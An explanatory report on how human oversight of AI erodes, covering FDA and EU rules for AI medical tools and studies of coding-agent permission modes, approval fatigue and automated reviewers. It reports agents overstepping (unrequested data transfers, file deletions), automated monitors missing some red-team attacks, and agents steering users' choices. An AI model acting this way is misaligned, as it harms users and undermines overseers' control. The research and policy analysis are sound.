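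### Whether the FDA has a say

Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. They would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission. UpDoc's maker, by contrast, obtained FDA clearance for its insulin software.

The company's argument has some merit, since states normally let only people they license renew prescriptions. But a product that does a doctor's task can still be a device under federal law, and Utah can't waive that law. Utah's agreement makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs, and the state says in its FAQ that the pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

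Doctronic would find it hard to use the exemption for decision support, which depends on a professional being able to review the software's advice. In stage 1, it could at least argue that its reviewing doctors fill that role. From stage 2, no doctor reviews the advice before the software acts on it, which strengthens the case for FDA review at the same point that the state reduces its own checks.

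The FDA has not pursued the issue. A spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and the newspaper describes the FDA's approach as hands-off. The scale of autonomy that the FDA proposed in August doesn't settle who has authority over Doctronic. For now, Utah's AI office decides whether the software can act alone.

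## AI agents whose users stop approving each step

AI agents work through tools, such as functions that read files, run commands or send messages. Software developers use agents the most. A developer might ask an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent will read the code, edit several files and run the test again. The developer chooses which steps need permission and, in Anthropic's Claude Code, can change that choice mid-task with a keyboard shortcut. An agent's user can stop checking its steps in a second, whereas Utah needed a signed agreement before software could renew prescriptions without a doctor checking them first.

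*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked downloads of public agent tools. The share of use involving tools that change something, for example by editing a file or making a payment, rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Stein points out that an agent's tools determine what it can do, while its configuration determines how much it does without asking for approval.

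### Permission modes

A permission prompt shows the user the agent's next action and waits for approval. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. OpenAI's Codex asks less often because it works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit files and run commands without approval. By default, it asks before it edits files outside the sandbox or runs a command that needs the network.

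| | Claude Code | Codex | Who checks a risky action first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step approval | Manual prompts | Default mode | The user |
| Automatic review | Auto mode | Auto-review | Another AI system |
| No review | Bypass permissions | Full Access | Nobody |

Users can also loosen step approval gradually, by clicking "don't ask again" or by writing a rule that allows any command beginning with "python". Such a rule lets the agent run almost any program, even though it looks narrow. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62 per cent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

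Both companies introduced automatic review in spring 2026 as a compromise. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A separate agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and rejecting seven. After four of the rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who would have had to answer 720 prompts without automatic review.

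In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewing agent caught 90 per cent of actions in which Codex went too far, such as transferring data without being asked. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the agent offers no guarantees and would not protect against a model that deliberately hid its intentions. Actions that pass this review are still autonomous, as is a potassium order that nobody reads.

### Anthropic's study of agent use

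The largest study of how people use these settings is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It used Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic could follow from start to finish, and 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Anthropic could not link those actions into sessions. For privacy reasons, its staff did not read the underlying data. Instead, Claude estimated how complex and risky each action was and whether a person was involved.

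People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times turned on fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions.

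The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which barely changed over the period. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, before falling back somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition probably contributed.

The comparison between new and experienced users covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to automate from the start. Because manual approval was the default, part of the increase may also come from users discovering a setting they would have preferred all along, as Anthropic acknowledges.

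### Less oversight or a different kind

Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, because a developer who follows the work and stops it when it goes wrong may understand it better than one who approves 200 steps one by one. Watching can also be enough when mistakes are easy to undo, and only 0.8 per cent of the actions in the customer data appeared irreversible.

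The same figures could also reflect a loss of oversight. Users may have stopped checking because the agent is usually right, and may interrupt more often only because they give it harder tasks. They interrupted 9 per cent of turns, but nobody knows how many of the rest they watched. Although only 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible, that is 8,000 in every million.

People's reasons for interrupting suggest that watching an agent does not fully replace approving its steps. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers, 57 per cent of whom said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Asked why they intervened, 65 per cent said the agent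 had misunderstood the task, but only 34 per cent said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Dangerous commands may be rare, but a developer can correct a misunderstanding several minutes late, while a deletion may finish before anyone can stop it.

Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who gave agents more freedom took more care in other ways, and found none. These developers approved actions without close review more often and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Knowing the risks didn't seem to lead to closer review either. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. This favours the view that oversight has eroded, but the survey did not measure how closely people watched, and people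 who use agents more may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The difference remained, however, after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 21 per cent said they approved them by default, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. 69 per cent said they interrupted or redirected agents while the agents were working. These totals don't show whether the people who stopped reading requests are the same people who interrupt or redirect agents.

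Some oversight also happens before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing the results. Someone who restricts what the agent can reach and then turns off approval prompts may be taking less risk than someone who leaves them on and approves everything.

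Anthropic could distinguish between the two readings by reporting interruptions separately for sessions with and without automatic approval, and by following the same users over time. If users who turn off approval prompts then start interrupting more, oversight has at least partly moved from approving steps to interrupting them. The timing of interruptions also matters, because stopping an agent after it has deleted files doesn't prevent the loss.

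The most direct test would be to plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in users' sessions, for example 100 in sessions with step approval and 100 in sessions with automatic approval. If users stopped 15 in the first group and 30 in the second, watching the agent would work better than approving each step. If they stopped 15 in the first group and 2 in the second, turning off the prompts would have removed most of their protection.

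### How much step approval protects

Anthropic has run half of that experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for it to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
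| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Requiring commands to pass both checks would have raised the total only to 89.6 per cent. In a direct measure of approval fatigue, the testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

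If ordinary users behave like the testers, step approval was already a weak safeguard, and users lose little protection by giving it up. But the testers weren't risking their own code, which may have made them less careful than a developer working on a live system. The experiment also compared manual approval with automatic review, so it didn't measure how many dangerous commands a person would stop by watching the agent.

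Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode. The manual group may have contained more dangerous work, since Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

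Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93 per cent that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March. This could mean only that most requests are harmless. But Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for the whole task, and users reject 39 per cent of those plans, so they evidently do disagree with the agent when they have something meaningful to judge. A single command may tell them too little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. Incident reports leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show whether automatic or manual approval is safer.

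Letting users write their own rules in advance has not solved the problem so far. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared these rules with step-by-step approval and automated review. In Salerno and colleagues' summary, the 113 participants' own rules blocked less unwanted behaviour than either alternative. Participants often set a rule to "ask", which brought the prompts back.

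Even a decision that the user clearly makes may not be independent. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 professional analysts work through a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. Each of four analytical decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were defensible. But an agent can settle a question without any change in its permissions, and the decision will still be recorded as the user's.

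### A developer studying its own product

Anthropic carried out or funded much of this research, and it benefits when people interrupt its agents less. Its *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. In February the company advised policymakers not to require human approval of every action, saying this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Six months later it stopped asking users for this approval by default.

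The advice may well be right, and the results with paid testers support it. Anthropic also disclosed many of its studies' limits, and without its records there would be no figures on millions of real interactions. But it chose what to measure and what to compare. It commissioned outside firms to attack auto mode, and one, Apollo Research, found that the strengthened version still missed 7 per cent of Apollo's artificial attacks. Those firms did not test whether users were paying attention. The independent surveys did ask about attention, but they rely on self-reports, and few people like to admit that they approve things unread.

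### Who could review the change

When a user turns off permission prompts, regulators usually have no earlier approval to reopen, because most coding agents were never reviewed for how much they could do alone. The FDA has begun asking how to handle agentic medical devices, though, and EU law imposes duties for some changes in a system's purpose.

Changing a default affects far more people than one user's choice does. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, as Hall (2026) also reported in *PSA*. In October, the company announced that it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps. No outside body had to agree, whereas a medical device maker that removed a confirmation step for all its customers would probably have needed a new 510(k).

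The new default removed a check for users who had been reading each prompt, unless they switched back, but added one for users who moved to it from bypass mode. Anthropic tested the change first and published the results, which makes it closer to planned automation than to drift, although the company set its own standard for success.

That leaves the company that deploys the agent as the most practical reviewer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows how a company can limit its staff to sandboxed modes, which rules out Full Access. Anthropic lets administrators set a default for the whole organisation or disable auto mode, and it promised customers on its Enterprise plan an email before their default changed. An administrator who gets this email should reassess the agent, particularly if the company has promised a client that a person approves each change to a live system. Freelancers and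 small teams may have no administrator to do this.

Companies have good reason not to let each employee decide how much autonomy an agent gets. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 28 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, while differences between activities, such as testing or security work, explained 2 per cent. Protection can therefore depend more on which developer is using the agent than on what the agent is working on. Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on which actions agents can take freely, which need approval and who checks the effects, and to keep a log of what agents do. Only 20 per cent of the developers they surveyed reported keeping one.

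Stein suggests that regulators monitor which tools agents are using, and tried this with British financial authorities for tools that make payments. This could warn a regulator early that agents were starting to move money. It would not show whether anyone approved the payments, because that depends on settings that probably only the agent's developer and the company using it can see.

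## What the FDA can see after approval and what it proposes

Once a medical device is on sale, the FDA depends mainly on makers, hospitals, clinicians and patients to tell it when something goes wrong. They are likely to notice a broken pump or a program that crashes, but much less likely to notice that doctors have stopped reading a screen. The agency has begun looking for better ways to monitor AI devices in use. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the devices' performance. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests. Later that year it hired a non-profit to build a monitoring system.

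### Reports, recalls, studies and inspections

The FDA keeps reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers and hospitals must file some of these reports, while clinicians and patients can file them voluntarily. The congressional watchdog GAO cites an analysis of ten years of FDA data that potentially linked devices of all kinds to more than 1.7 million injuries and 83,000 deaths. Each report records a suspicion, so the links are unconfirmed. Nobody can calculate an injury rate from the database because it doesn't show how often people used a device without trouble.

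| Tool | What sets it off | What it could show about the potassium tool |
|---|---|---|
| Report to MAUDE | Somebody suspects the device | An overdose, if staff connect it with the tool |
| Recall | The maker or the FDA finds a fault in the product | A defective version of the software |
| Ordered study | The FDA decides it needs more data | Possibly how often doctors change the dose |
| Inspection | FDA staff visit the maker | Complaints, risk files and decisions not to seek a new 510(k) |

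In a recall, the maker corrects or withdraws a faulty product, and for software the correction is often an update. The potassium tool has no fault to correct, because it recommends the same doses as before and the hospital is using a setting that came with the tool.

The FDA could learn more by ordering a study. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets it require a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already on sale, so in principle it could tell the maker to count how often doctors reject a dose. But the law allows such orders only for certain devices, such as those whose failure would probably have serious consequences for health. The think tank Paragon Institute (2025) notes that the FDA has called this authority limited and admitted that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. Paragon favours studying the AI devices whose outputs give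 objective reasons to doubt their consistency. That would be an efficient way to look for performance drift, but it would miss the potassium tool, whose outputs are perfectly consistent.

### What studies of reports and recalls have found

For a 2024 article in npj Digital Medicine, Jessica Handley and colleagues at MedStar Health, an American hospital group, read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the events described in 108 of the reports. Another 148 contained too little information to tell.

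In the same journal in 2025, Boris Babic and colleagues examined a larger set of 943 reports, which they linked to 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. A few products accounted for most of the reports, and many reports were missing basic information. A device with no reports may be safe or little used, or its errors may have gone unnoticed, and the database doesn't show which.

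Recalls are rarer. Branden Lee and colleagues found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices (JAMA Health Forum, 2025). About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. The early recalls would fit with hospitals quickly finding faults that testing had missed. Autonomy drift may take years to develop, and even then the product may have no fault.

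### Why an accepted error rarely looks like a malfunction

Under the FDA's reporting rules, a malfunction is a device's failure to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the FDA cleared the potassium tool on evidence that 95 per cent of its recommendations were right, 50 wrong doses in 1,000 are within its specification. Once a doctor presses "confirm", the patient's record also shows the dose as the doctor's order, so an investigator may reasonably treat an overdose as a medical error.

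The duty to report a death or serious injury that a device may have contributed to applies even when the user made a mistake. A hospital should report a serious potassium overdose that followed an unread recommendation, for example. But someone first has to suspect the tool, and a hospital patient's potassium can rise for many other reasons, including kidney failure. A missing stroke alert is even harder to connect with an injury, because the result looks like an ordinary late diagnosis.

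In the first section's example, the FDA would learn of few of the wrong doses. These rose from 14 to 42 a month when doctors judged fewer cases. If one wrong dose in ten causes a serious injury and staff connect a quarter of those injuries with the tool, the hospital would file about one report a month, up from one every three months. An FDA analyst might notice the increase, but it could also mean that the hospital was using the tool for three times as many patients. If the agency asked the maker to investigate, the maker would test the model and find that it was still 95 per cent accurate.

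The report form has fields for the product, the patient, the outcome and who was operating the device, but not for whether the clinician read the output, how long they looked at it or whether hospital rules allowed them to reject it. A conscientious reporter can put this in the written description. However, the person who knows that the output went unchecked may be the clinician who should have checked it, and they may be reluctant to report that.

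ECRI, the non-profit that the FDA later hired, studies patient safety and evaluates medical equipment. It has pointed out that health care has no central way to track how often AI tools produce wrong or misleading outputs, or how often those outputs reach a patient. The second rate is more useful for detecting autonomy drift, because it rises when people stop catching errors, even if the software makes no more of them.

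### The request for comment in 2025

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. According to its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), many of these devices are tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which were "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency wanted to hear about methods that hospitals already used on a large scale.

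Most of the FDA's questions concerned performance drift. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) describes the driving concern as whether devices stay safe and effective throughout their lives. But the FDA also asked what should prompt a more intensive assessment, and how "clinical usage patterns and user interactions" affect performance over time. It acknowledged that users' behaviour and the way a device fits into a workflow can matter too.

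Those questions don't quite cover autonomy drift, because they treat users' behaviour as something that might change how well the device performs. A hospital could truthfully answer that usage patterns had no effect on accuracy even if its doctors were confirming every dose without reading it. The agency's own research also emphasises performance. The programme described in FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* aims to detect changes in a device's inputs, monitor its outputs and explain changes in performance.

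Manufacturers told the FDA that its existing rules were enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes one group's argument that every manufacturer must already gather feedback, handle complaints, deal with faulty products and use what it learns to improve them. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, also favoured this system. A second set of rules for the same purpose would add cost. But feedback and complaints come from customers, and a hospital that is pleased to have fewer clicks has no reason to complain.

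The American Hospital Association wrote to the FDA on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations (*AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). According to the trade magazine 24x7, the association asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices, fit any new requirements into existing rules and address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources. A small hospital, for example, may have nobody who can analyse software logs.

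Manufacturers and hospitals both had good reasons to resist new duties, but autonomy drift is hard to measure without work from at least one of them. The manufacturer may know how long the doctor spent on the screen, while the hospital knows whether the patient received the dose and what happened next.

### The contract with ECRI

ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, revealed the FDA contract at a conference in Las Vegas on 18 November 2026, and ECRI (2026) announced it formally on 3 December. The contract is meant to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Schabacker was looking for American hospitals to help develop the monitoring method but didn't say what the contract was worth or when the work would finish.

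*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals for an advisory group until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use, and then publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluation reports. If data collection starts only when recruitment ends, there won't be a full year of data until March 2028.

Yesil describes the targets as algorithmic drift and "integration errors", meaning problems in how software fits into a hospital's systems. Integration errors might include a changed default or a rushed approval step, but a dashboard that shows only sensitivity and specificity would show neither.

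At the conference, Schabacker described a hospital that requires a clinician to look at every X-ray the AI has interpreted. A clinician can satisfy that rule with a brief glance, and the hospital still won't know how often its reviewers catch serious errors. He wants hospitals to decide what the reviewer should check and how to audit whether the check works. They should also decide who can override a device, take it out of use and bring it back. ECRI is still developing its method with hospitals, so it could include such an audit.

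The results may look better than practice elsewhere, because hospitals that volunteer for an advisory group on AI probably supervise their software more carefully than others. ECRI could partly correct for this by recruiting small hospitals and helping them collect data.

ECRI has also opened its existing network for reporting device problems to reports about AI, and has begun to receive them. The network may collect reports that never reach MAUDE, though it too depends on somebody noticing a problem.

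### The two axes of the 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI devices, with 26 questions for the public. The paper places each device function on two axes, one for how independently the function acts and one for how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis. A function can give information, such as a patient's risk of future heart trouble, without directing anyone to act. It can direct an action, for example by strongly urging a patient to seek emergency care. It can take an action, such as prescribing a drug, under a health professional's supervision, or it can do so autonomously. These positions closely match the four steps in the first section, except that the FDA's second position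 covers any advice that directs an action, including advice to a patient.

The second axis separates functions that act with similar independence. The examples come from Crowell & Moring and from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance.

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
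| Action | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

A clot-dissolving drug can cause fatal bleeding in a patient who shouldn't have had it, so it makes sense to ask for more evidence about software that orders one. The FDA is also considering placing measurements and laboratory tests higher on the second axis, even though they don't direct anyone to act, because users often can't tell whether the result is right. It may do the same for software that patients use themselves.

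The FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't necessarily make the output less directive.

A conversation can therefore move along the first axis partway through. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot what a potassium reading of 5.9 means, and it explains the normal range. The patient mentions a heart drug and a supplement, then asks about tonight's tablets. A few messages later, the chatbot replies that people with these results usually leave out the supplement. It has gone from informing the patient to directing a treatment, with no change to the software. A test of single questions and answers could miss this.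 The FDA is considering assessing such products over realistic conversations, and one of its proposed tests would check whether a device goes beyond its permitted scope over many messages.

### Monitoring after a device is on sale

Generative AI can give different answers to similar questions, and testing can cover only a small part of what users might ask. The FDA therefore suggests three kinds of monitoring after sale, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes:

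- Re-benchmarking would repeat tests of the device against fixed pass marks, both on a schedule and after events such as a change to the underlying model.
- In sample-based review, independent clinicians would judge a selection of real inputs and outputs against set criteria.
- Drift monitoring would look for declining performance caused by changes in the patients, the data or the model's components.

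Test results from before approval would be the baseline for re-benchmarking. Suppose a device correctly advised 96 of 100 simulated patients with chest pain to seek emergency care when the FDA reviewed it. After an update, the maker would repeat the test, and a score of 88 of 100 might indicate that the new version was unsafe. The FDA also asks whether another AI system could do some of the monitoring, and how to evaluate that system.

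Many makers build their products on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company develops and updates. An update to that model could change a medical product even if its maker does nothing. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate such changes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract might require the model's developer to notify the maker of updates, and a maker could keep its product on one version of the model. Innolitics has proposed running the tests every night to catch unannounced changes by morning.

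The FDA also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the model's developer would describe the training data, known failures and plans for announcing updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications but would still have to prove that their finished devices were safe. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information, and asks what would make such files useful.

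The options for handling product changes range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation in advance. A predetermined change control plan could cover some changes, though Hall Render doubts that makers can specify every change to a generative product beforehand.

Re-benchmarking could catch one form of autonomy drift, in which an updated model gives more directive answers. For example, it might start telling patients exactly how many tablets to take, when the old model told them to call the clinic. A test of medical knowledge alone might not show this change, so the maker would also need to score how directive the answers are.

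### Accepting more uncertainty before approval

The FDA's most important question is whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if there is more monitoring after the device goes on sale. If it did, a maker might have to do less testing before sale.

Innolitics argues strongly for this trade. A study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, often months before launch, and may cost more than a small company can afford. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted, and it continues as the product changes. Innolitics sells this kind of work and proposed the same trade to an FDA committee in 2024, so it has an interest in the outcome. But its point about changing products is a good one. Breast screening software had moved to a new version by the time the main Swedish trial reported its final results.

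Monitoring finds errors only after patients have encountered them. Suppose a device gives 50,000 pieces of advice a month, clinicians review a random 300, and the share of advice that is dangerously wrong doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. The reviewers would expect to find six dangerous errors a month instead of three, but chance alone could have produced five or six in a month before the increase. If the maker investigates only when reviewers find at least seven, it will have a false alarm in about 3 per cent of months before the increase. After the increase, it will have only about a 40 per cent chance of noticing each month, so it will take two and a half months on average. In that time, the device would give about 1,250 more pieces of dangerous advice than it would have at the old rate.

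A larger sample would shorten the wait, and the drawback might be acceptable for advice about a rash but probably not for chest pain. The trade-off is easiest to defend where errors do little harm, show up quickly and can be corrected, and where the maker has agreed in advance what result would make it withdraw the product. The second axis could help the FDA decide where to allow this trade-off.

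The trade also depends on makers keeping their promises once they have permission to sell. Dexcom was still revising the protocol for its required study of the G5 nearly three years after approval. FDA Law Blog notes that the FDA's earlier guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. The same article raises the more basic problem that a maker has to specify what a generative device should do before setting pass marks for it, and the FDA doesn't discuss how to specify this for open-ended outputs.

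*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, called for holding makers accountable for these devices. The group also supported change control plans and joint federal and state sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. Such a sandbox might have brought the FDA into Utah's prescription pilot from the start.

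Makers, hospitals and patients would probably disagree about how much testing to require before approval and how much to leave to monitoring afterward. With shorter testing, a maker gets to market sooner and can pay for monitoring out of sales. A hospital might have to supply the records and the clinicians' time. Patients could get a useful product sooner but would bear the harm from whatever the testing missed. The FDA asks how to divide the monitoring among makers, clinicians, health care institutions and others.

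### What the paper commits the FDA to

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a change in policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. FDA Law Blog thinks the testing before sale would fit within existing processes, but that the monitoring after sale, which is the part most relevant to autonomy drift, may need new powers.

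Comments closed on 19 October. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would help the FDA develop future guidance, and Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Covington warns that formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. But it authorised the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had expressly allowed them. The agency could similarly ask for monitoring in individual clearances before it has a general policy.

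### Whether the monitoring would notice a changed setting

Suppose the FDA adopted all three kinds of monitoring, and the potassium tool used generative AI, so the paper applied to it. Suppose also that a hospital switched on the fifteen-minute automatic setting. On the FDA's first axis, the tool would move from directing an action to taking one under supervision. It would be acting autonomously if nobody was watching overnight.

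| Monitoring | What it examines | Result after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Re-benchmarking | Answers to standard test cases | The same doses as before |
| Sample-based review | Real recommendations | Still 95 per cent correct |
| Drift monitoring | Patients, data and model | No change |

Re-benchmarking has the best chance of catching the switch to autonomous use. The FDA wants makers to test the finished product "as configured and intended to be deployed", and a change in "deployment architecture" could trigger a new test. For devices that carry out several steps, one proposed test checks for a human checkpoint before an irreversible action. That test should clearly show the missing checkpoint if the maker runs it with the fifteen-minute setting on. But the maker would have to learn that the hospital had turned the setting on, or test every available setting before sale. If doctors stop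 reading the tool's output, the configuration hasn't changed, so there is nothing new to test.

Sample-based review could detect both changes if the reviewers also recorded whether each recommendation took effect. Out of 200 recommendations, about ten would be wrong. If doctors judge 90 per cent of cases and catch four in five of the errors in those cases, they should stop about seven of the ten. If they judge only 20 per cent, they should stop one or two. The reviewers would see this difference even if the tool's accuracy stayed the same. They would need the hospital's medication records as well as the maker's logs, and probably several months of samples, because each sample would contain only about ten errors.

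The FDA has also recognised that for some devices it may make more sense to evaluate the clinician and the AI as a team when makers gather evidence before approval. If makers repeated that evaluation each year in ordinary hospitals, they could check whether clinicians were still catching errors. Routine records would still be necessary, because clinicians who knew about the test might be more careful than usual.

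Even with these additions, the paper would leave out most of the medical software in the earlier sections. Stroke triage tools, breast screening software and Epic's sepsis model don't generate open-ended answers, and neither does the potassium tool as first described. The ECRI contract could cover more of them because it applies to AI-enabled devices generally. A system built around authorised devices might still leave out Epic's model, which hospitals use without FDA authorisation.

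## European and British rules on changed purpose and autonomy

European law places duties on the organisations that use AI as well as on its makers. Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital must assign capable people to oversee a system, and it can take on the maker's legal role if it changes the system enough. Most of these duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. Older laws on medical devices and personal data already apply and cover some of the same issues.

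### What counts as a substantial modification

The AI Act's strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI and much of the software used for hiring or credit scoring. Before selling one, the maker (the "provider" in the Act) needs a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. An independent organisation called a notified body takes part in the assessment for most medical AI, while the provider of hiring software carries it out alone.

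Under Article 43(4), the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with the same user. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider set out in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, much like changes covered by a PCCP in the United States.

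Human oversight is itself one of the requirements. Article 14 requires a system's design to let people understand its limits, override it and stop it, and to help them stay aware of automation bias. A change that defeats this oversight can therefore be a substantial modification even if the model is as accurate as before. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists changes to oversight arrangements among those that may affect compliance.

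Under this definition, a change that the first assessment covered is never substantial, and CERRE points out that providers can decide how broadly to define that assessment. The maker of the potassium tool could ask for approval of both manual and automatic ordering at the start. It would then need evidence that automatic ordering was safe, but a hospital could turn on automatic ordering years later without prompting another review, as under the American rules.

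CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial change, but warns that this would burden providers. It generally wants routine updates left out of the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series of papers. They have an obvious interest in that position, though frequent reassessment could also delay useful fixes.

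### When a deployer becomes the provider

Article 25 makes a deployer the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- makes a substantial modification to it
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital in this position must meet the provider's obligations, including the new conformity assessment. The American rules on changed devices, by contrast, mostly concern the firm selling the product. The table applies the European rules to the potassium tool, assuming that the oversight assessed at the start included a doctor's confirmation.

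| What happens | Substantial modification? | Provider afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's update removes the confirm step | Probably | The maker |
| The hospital writes a script that presses "confirm" | Probably | The hospital |
| The hospital turns on the maker's fifteen-minute setting | Unclear | Depends on the first assessment |
| Doctors stop reading the recommendations | Probably not, as nobody has changed the system | The maker |

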